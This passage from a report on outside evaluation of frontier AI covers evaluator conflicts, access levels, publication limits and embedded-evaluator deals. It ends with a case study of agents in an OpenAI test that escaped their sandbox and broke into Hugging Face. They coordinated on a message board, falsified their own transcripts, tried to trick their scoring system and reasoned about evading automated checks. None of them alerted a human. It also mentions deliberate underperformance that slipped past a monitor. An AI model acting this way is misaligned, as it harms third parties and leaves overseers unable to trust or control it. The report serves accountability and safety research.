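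METR uses a broader test than the checklist. Staff write down any potential conflicts of interest in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and they are likely to judge their colleagues more charitably than a stranger would.

Critics also object that people in the field share an outlook. Many people in AI safety belong to or have worked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival, and charities connected with the movement have funded much of the field. Curi reported that critics had singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, and that some White House officials and AI executives considered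 existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, a charity associated with effective altruism, before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

These accusations imply different errors. Evaluators who are close to a company might be lenient, while people who fear AI might exaggerate what it can do. Some could do both if they see one developer as a responsible ally and another as a danger. A shared outlook can also influence which tests receive funding. Evaluators who mainly fear catastrophe may give less attention to problems such as bias in hiring, and no individual's conflict-of-interest form would reveal this.

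Alarming results don't necessarily harm a developer. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence of dangerous abilities can work as advertising, since a model that can plan an attack looks like a powerful product. Developers can encourage this through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. An alarming report could therefore serve a developer's interests, just as a reassuring one could, and doesn't prove that the evaluator is independent.

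*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations can prevent harm only if laws require companies to act on them, yet evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against such laws. This is almost the opposite of the complaint about effective altruism. The essay argues from evaluators' incentives, much as Bak-Coleman argues from their connections. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues had a second team without such ties repeat the same tests and compared the results, but no researcher has yet done this for AI evaluations.

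### Government institutes

Government testers are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' money or private donations. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the government's technology department and grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Legislatures and ministers decide their budgets, so a developer cannot punish them for a harsh report by withholding a fee.

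Politicians can change what government institutes work on. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It directed the institute toward serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A government can therefore evaluate a developer's models while considering becoming its customer, though different officials may handle the two jobs.

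In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its direction. The department made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI was also to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It therefore examines American companies and represents their interests abroad, which would be an obvious conflict of interest for a private auditor.

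The effect of political direction is easier to see in which models are tested than in the results. In September 2025, after the White House called for assessments of Chinese AI, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models performed worse than American models and were much easier for attackers to hijack. Outside researchers could repeat these tests because DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, but they cannot repeat CAISI's private tests of unreleased American models.

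Both institutes have published some results about American companies' models, including joint reports in late 2024 on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The British institute has also published research on testing methods, a free software package called Inspect for running evaluations, and a December 2025 report on trends across the models it had tested. But much of their work on particular models reaches the public only as a summary in the developer's system card, which gives the developer a say in how readers learn about a government test.

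Government institutes recruit from the same small community as private evaluators. Christiano was head of AI safety at the American institute before he joined the OpenAI foundation's board, and the British institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Public employment rules may limit officials' financial conflicts, but they can't remove ties to friends and former colleagues.

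Neither institute can legally compel a developer to hand over a model before release. In September 2026, Curi described the American process as voluntary, and a White House official said that the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted. The institutes therefore share METR's main weakness, although a government, unlike METR, can threaten to legislate. The timing of access can depend heavily on the developer. Google told *Time* magazine in August 2025 that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute only after releasing it to the public that March.

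## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Before a model's release, outside evaluators can test only what the developer lets them see. They may see only the model's answers, or may learn things their contracts forbid them to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to relax these limits on access and publication, and then began negotiating the details with the evaluators.

### What each level of access can show

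*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how deeply evaluators can examine a model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. It describes four levels of access to the model itself.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they can conclude | What they can't conclude |
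|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | What ordinary users can get from the model | Whether safeguards are hiding a dangerous ability |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers before release | That a danger exists, if they find one | That no danger exists, if they find none |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind the model's words and some internal signals, and train the model further on their own data | How likely a given answer is, and a firmer upper limit on ability | Whether a full inspection would reveal hidden behavior |
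| White-box | Inspect and change all the model's internal workings | The most accurate estimate of what the model can do | Whether the company uses and monitors the model safely |

Black-box tests can reveal dangerous behavior but can't rule it out, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator who watches 300 independent runs will miss it about 74 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

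Grey-box access can reduce this problem. A language model assigns a probability to every word fragment it might write next and then picks one. Black-box evaluators see only the chosen fragment, but grey-box evaluators also see the probabilities, so they can measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers. Evaluators still have to run long tasks, such as a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, many times.

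The label "black-box" covers very different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions of the model, checkpoints (copies saved during training), the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch off the classifiers. An evaluator with all of these can often tell whether a model failed a task, refused it, or underperformed on purpose, which an evaluator who sees only the finished answers of a fully protected model usually can't. But written reasoning has become less reliable as evidence, as OpenAI found when its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors.

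Developers can also share information about the model. Charnock and colleagues cover training data, the settings and tools of the released product, internal test results, and safeguards. They give minimal, substantial and comprehensive versions of each:

- **Training data.** A list of excluded topics gives a rough idea of what the model may have learned. The proportion of data on subjects with both peaceful and dangerous uses helps evaluators choose where to look. Only the comprehensive version lets them search the data under supervision. Even then, they learn what the model has read and not what it can do.
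- **Product settings.** The standing instructions given to the model may explain a refusal that looks like inability. Details of its tools show what it could do with an ability once released.
- **Internal tests.** The minimal version may be a yes-or-no statement. METR, for example, once received a statement from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's own. Full reports and transcripts would let evaluators see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.
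- **Safeguards.** A list shows that a safeguard exists. Error rates show how often it fails in the developer's tests, and direct access lets evaluators attack it themselves.

One kind of access can't always replace another. For example, evaluators who know everything about a model's training data may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, unless they can examine the model's internal workings.

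Charnock and colleagues designed their classification for tests of dangerous abilities, and it has no category for interviews with staff. Yet staff and internal documents may be the only evidence on some questions about the company's conduct, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale told NPR. They can also be mistaken or have grievances, so evaluators need records to check what employees tell them.

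The classification has three overall levels, and Charnock and colleagues suggest when each might be suitable. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a small update or a low-risk model, while white-box access with comprehensive information might suit a model that is far more capable than its predecessors. This is circular, because the developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding how closely outsiders may examine it for dangers.

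### Days, weeks and the final version

Outside evaluators often have only days with a model. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

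According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short evaluation that finds nothing therefore shows little. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and concluded in *Scheming research* that its tests gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Extra information also helps little if evaluators have no time to read it.

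Longer tests take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. A developer may also change the model so much over 20 business days that the version evaluators test no longer resembles the one it releases.

However long evaluators spend with the final version of a model, they cannot see everything that happened earlier in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model used inside a company could also try to corrupt the training of its successor, and the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion, though its point about timing does not depend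 on that interest.

METR had already tried an approach that wasn't tied to a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that could disclose only the non-public information the companies had approved.

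### From written approval to editorial independence

OpenAI's standard terms had been stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes what the company called illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. One excerpt required evaluators to submit any publication for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". It also defined confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the contract.

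An evaluator bound by those terms could not publish an unwelcome result without permission, and could not freely explain why it hadn't published. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that had come out after such reviews. Those reports show that OpenAI allowed some publications, but not whether it ever refused any. "Factual accuracy" is also a broad ground for review, since a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether a conclusion is a fact or an interpretation.

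Another, less restrictive excerpt let researchers publish noncommercial or academic work without approval if it was based on models that OpenAI had made generally available. The tightest control therefore applied to work on unreleased models, which outsiders had no other way to check.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access". An open letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for the offer, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

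In the private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13. The companies worried that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

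Reuters' sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

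The sources were anonymous and described ongoing talks, so their account is weak evidence of what any final contract contains. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it kept approval rights over some reports after Amodei's promise. A probationary period may prevent technical mistakes, but it gives the company the most control over new evaluators, who have the most reason to please it if they want the work to continue.

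METR had dealt with Anthropic before. According to Anthropic, the six METR employees who moved into its offices in October could decide for themselves what to publish. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly. NPR said this raised concerns that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. The report shows that METR could publish an alarming conclusion about its host, but not whether Anthropic asked for cuts.

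### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Less is publicly known about the terms for METR and Goodfire than about those for the other two, so their entries in the last two columns of the table rely on OpenAI's general statements about its evaluators.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | OpenAI's redaction right | Can the evaluator disclose cuts? |
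|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Pre-approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks | None listed in its terms | Can request removal of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
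| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of monitoring | Unclear | Unclear | Removal of confidential information | Yes, at least for large cuts |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Unclear | Removal of confidential information | Yes, at least for large cuts |

METR appears to have considerable freedom within a narrow subject. It will examine misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, during one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and will have checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records. It could therefore reach a well-supported conclusion about that run, but could not assume that the conclusion applied to other runs.

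Goodfire's work is harder to classify as outside evaluation because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. The post also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

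Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

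Transluce will reveal these limits by publishing what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can challenge them by taking disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or by raising concerns with the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over the company, will also receive the unredacted report, but the public has to trust the committee to act on anything missing from the published version.

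The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap in what the public can learn. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception by an unreleased model, it could tell only OpenAI and the committee. The public report would describe released models, whose behavior might be much better.

The agreements fall short of Altman's September promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied to critics that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepted that the partners were credible and the investigations valuable, but concluded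 that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment.

Both sides can be right. An evaluator with the training records of one large run may learn more about that run than most employees know. But an employee who overhears a worry about another project can follow it up, while an evaluator can't if the subject is outside the agreed scope. OpenAI called this assessment a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader one in early 2027.

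### What Apollo may publish from a conversation

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone turned off a monitoring system for a weekend while an unreleased model was in use. Apollo asks OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI confirms the outage, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines but the monitoring records show a two-day gap, Apollo can publish what the records show, though OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. If OpenAI declines and there are no records, Apollo can't report the outage, but it can report that it asked for a statement and didn't get one, and that this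 weakens its conclusion about monitoring.

Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an engineer may have misunderstood a routine test or be repeating a rumor, and a false accusation in an evaluator's report could do lasting damage. The rule also prevents OpenAI from keeping a fact out of the report merely by refusing to confirm it, as long as Apollo can find other evidence.

Its weakness is that a false rumor and an unwelcome truth can lead to the same published statement. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but not what the engineer said. Some important facts are also poorly documented. If managers discouraged staff from reporting problems, several employees might give matching accounts of it but have no document to prove it. It is unclear whether those accounts would count as independent evidence.

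Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but isn't on the pre-approved list. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a concern without alerting the company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain the limits on what evaluators may see and publish, as an essential part of the agreement. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published a year earlier, even the existence of such limits could have been confidential.

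### The dismissal of three researchers

Employees already had reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. On October 8, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

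Both accounts could be correct, because the accusation is about what the researchers did and their warning is about where the company was heading. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what information reached METR, whether OpenAI had cleared it for sharing, and how the company had treated similar cases. These details are especially important because Korbak had been a technical contact, a job that requires passing on some internal information.

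When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors got employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak is a dismissed employee and may be bitter, but the published terms also suggest that each evaluator has a specific job.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. Companies also need to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, or they could not safely share secrets with staff. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators if they don't know what they are allowed to say. Clear written permission would protect them better than a general promise of openness. The pre-approved list may give the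 employees on it that protection but make conversations with everyone else look suspect.

### Which restrictions the risks justify

Developers have good reasons to restrict evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that grey-box access reveals probabilities that can help someone work out a model's size and design. Evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Test transcripts can describe dangerous pathogens or ways around a safeguard, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

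Most of these risks can be addressed by controlling how evaluators work. Evaluators could query a model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy, read sensitive files in a secure room, and use temporary accounts that record every action. Charnock and colleagues argue that such measures, many already common in other industries, can probably make deeper access safe enough. They also suggest that the benefits might outweigh the risks, because companies often choose outside assessment even when no law requires it. That inference is weak, since a company that accepts three days of black-box testing has not shown that it would gain from white-box access.

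Technical tools might eventually make some of the trust between developers and evaluators unnecessary. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators also have secrets to protect from developers. Unpublished test questions are one example. The paper explores cryptography and special hardware that could keep both sides' information private. These tools can be slow with large models, and they can't protect information that people exchange in conversation.

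Limits on publication need a separate justification, because a well-protected evaluator still has to decide what to print. The risks justify some limits better than others:

- **Removing hazardous details** has strong support. Readers can learn that a model helped with a dangerous step in making a pathogen without learning the step.
- **Delaying publication** makes sense when attackers could exploit a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on responsible disclosure periods, as such delays are often called. A delay needs an end date, or it can become a ban.
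- **Barring simultaneous work for a rival** protects trade secrets and reduces conflicts of interest. It also ties up scarce experts, so a long ban could leave other developers with weaker evaluators.
- **Having employees watch the evaluators** can prevent copying, but it makes it harder for other staff to speak freely. A record of which files the evaluators opened would protect the files without this effect.
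- **Approving the whole report** goes further than any of these risks requires. If a developer can identify a secret, it can ask for the secret to come out and leave the rest alone.
- **Banning all results on internal-only models** is also broader than necessary. Exact scores could tell competitors how advanced an unreleased model is, but a statement that it evaded a safeguard need not.
- **Keeping the evaluation terms secret** has the weakest justification. Readers can learn who had the right to cut a report without learning anything about the model's design.

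Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what readers need to judge the danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap could lead to arguments and redactions. If a new training method taught a model to deceive its monitors, for example, the method would be both a valuable secret and the cause of the problem. An evaluator could report the deception without describing the method, but other developers would not know to avoid it.

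The companies also have a financial interest in how such arguments end. Reuters noted that both were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major public share sales, so an embarrassing finding could be costly even if it contained no secret. This makes it valuable that Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, although OpenAI could still call an unfavorable fact confidential.

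The right to disclose redactions partly guards against that kind of misuse. Apollo can explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. This difference matters if OpenAI removes evidence that Transluce has seen and still believes, because readers would have less reason to accept Transluce's conclusion even though it hadn't changed.

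### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test public models through ordinary accounts. They have no confidential information to redact and need no approval for their reports, but the terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which researchers must attempt in order to find out whether the safeguards work. An automated system that detects a series of dangerous requests can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, so the company may close the researcher's account.

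In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who evaluate AI systems or attack them to find weaknesses ("red teaming"). Under a legal safe harbor, developers would commit not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, developers would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts.

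The model comes from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and promise not to sue those who report them responsibly. AI developers have had their own researcher access programs, but Longpre and colleagues considered these an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part. They suggested independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers instead, or companies could offer a fair appeal to researchers whose accounts they suspend.

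One objection to safe harbors is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Vetting reduces this risk for the technical safe harbor, but it can also exclude capable people without a university or a known employer. The legal safe harbor protects only people whose conduct meets the rules, so it wouldn't protect someone who used a model to break into a hospital. A company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action.

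A safe harbor would help most with questions that many people can investigate through a public product, such as whether a safeguard fails in less common languages or after a long conversation. If a contracted evaluator had reported that the safeguard was sound, outside researchers could test whether it held under those conditions and publish the results without the developer's permission. A safe harbor would not give them access to an unreleased model, its training records, or the version without safeguards.

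## A case in detail: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. Their 91-page report, published on August 26, details what OpenAI let the investigators see, ask and publish.

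### What the investigators could ask

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the investigation. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked as METR's contractor. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started in its offices that evening. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for a total of six days.

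OpenAI set the period under investigation from June 26, when it said an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software service, to July 13, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But nearly all the records it supplied began on July 7 or later.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed. METR had earlier proposed questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh could shift some of the blame onto the test's design, but it was fair to ask because the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be hacked in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways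 to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The agreement left out:

- the agents' earlier misbehavior during training, which went back to May
- their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems after July 13
- whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, or could have been worse in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended
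- OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and the claims in its own report

None of the seven questions were about what OpenAI's staff had known or why they had let the tests continue, so the outside report could include a lot about the agents but little about the company's responsibility.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to request each set of records. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

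### How the evidence grew

OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts on their first visit and about 200 more later. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full record of the messages agents had left for one another arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how much was missing.

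The investigators asked for broader data on August 3, but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take a lot of time. On the second visit, the investigators checked 100 random messages to measure how much was missing. They found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then offered a much larger set.

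For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts in total, and more than 70,000 messages and files. When they traced another 100 random messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Many transcripts still had small gaps, so they concluded that they had just over 90 percent of the activity on the message board.

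The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, although every case they saw was a small test. An investigation that ended after the planned two days would probably have missed it. Because the same three people studied the same incident each time, this is fairly direct evidence that more time and access can reveal more.

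### Relying on AI to read the records

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior and wrote well over a thousand pages. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

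The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents were also sometimes too generous to the agents they were studying. Semafor highlighted a case in which an attacking agent used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code. The analysis agent did not clearly identify this as malicious. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

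METR found no specific case of the analysis agents lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. One of the investigators wrote, in comments republished by The Code, that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from these tools, but that understanding such incidents would probably get harder.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. When an analysis agent traced a message or identified a falsified entry, the investigators could check its work against the records. A finding that something rarely happened is harder to check. For example, METR reported that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely about evading people. An analysis agent inclined to excuse deception could have overlooked evidence against that finding. A model from another developer would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, though it could have made similar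 mistakes.

### Redactions and the summary statement

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report, and almost everything in the transcripts was non-public. Its later agreement with Apollo barred it from redacting findings only because they were unfavorable, but METR describes no such protection for this investigation. The terms were still better than those for a review of OpenAI's testing methods the year before, when METR (2025) had to submit its whole post for the company's approval.

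When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the gap. To cover cases where they could not agree, a summary statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed an important fact and refused to let the investigators mention it, the investigators could have changed this statement to warn readers without revealing the fact.

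The statement relies on the investigators' judgment of what was important, and their conclusions answer only the seven agreed questions. If a missing fact mattered to some other question, such as whether a manager had ignored an alarm, readers might not learn of the omission from the statement.

Many of the redactions noted in the report concern technical details, such as the exact size of the experiments. A more important one removes some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which could help explain the model's behavior. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the omitted quotations and marked the paraphrases, but readers can't check these against the original words.

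OpenAI influenced the text in other ways. The investigators sent it six versions between August 1 and August 21, and it responded four times. Based on OpenAI's feedback, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." The summary statement covers only missing information, so it gives readers no assurance about these changes.

METR admitted that concern for future cooperation affected its judgment calls, which is especially relevant to such edits. Wanting to protect its own relationships with companies is less public-spirited than wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders in, but either is a reason to use gentler wording.

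Readers can accept that the investigators stand by their conclusions and still trust some parts of the report more than others. Tact has little effect on a count of falsified transcripts, but it could have much more on which limitations the investigators stressed, how hard they resisted a redaction, and how warmly they thanked OpenAI. METR's praise for the investigation as "an excellent precedent" therefore deserves more caution than its findings about the agents.

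### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, drawing partly on the outside investigation. OpenAI had seen several drafts of METR's report and could take account of the findings. METR did not see the company's report before publication, so the outside investigators had no chance to respond to OpenAI's version of events first.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but judged that the scoring system might reject answers they had not earned. METR and Redwood explained that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scoring system worked so that the agents could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports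 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully might stop an agent trying to steal them, but would do little to stop one trying to deceive whoever checks its work.

The reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors used logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI meant attempts to rewrite past entries, which METR also never saw succeed. Neither report explains the discrepancy. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and had the right to redact non-public information, but this did not prevent METR from contradicting it on these two points.

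METR's report also showed that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz found METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's. In his view, OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture.

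OpenAI's report nevertheless covers important events that the outside investigators could not investigate. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

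These admissions are unflattering, which makes them more credible, but nobody outside the company checked them for METR's report. Nor did anyone outside check OpenAI's claims about its fixes for the report, such as the claim that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers, not to report to the public.

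Several questions remained open after both reports:

- **What happened inside OpenAI's systems after July 13?** Platformer noted that agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster by July 19, but that OpenAI had said very little about what followed.
- **Why did staff let the test continue in June?** OpenAI reported the decision but not the reasoning, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.
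- **When did the board's safety committee learn of the breaches?** The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) put this question to OpenAI on September 9, and also asked what part the committee had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors.
- **What exactly did OpenAI tell the agents to do?** METR described the instructions in general terms, and Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt.
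- **Why did so many agents stop at once early on July 12?** METR suspected an outside process had ended their runs but could not establish the cause.

### A full investigation and this one

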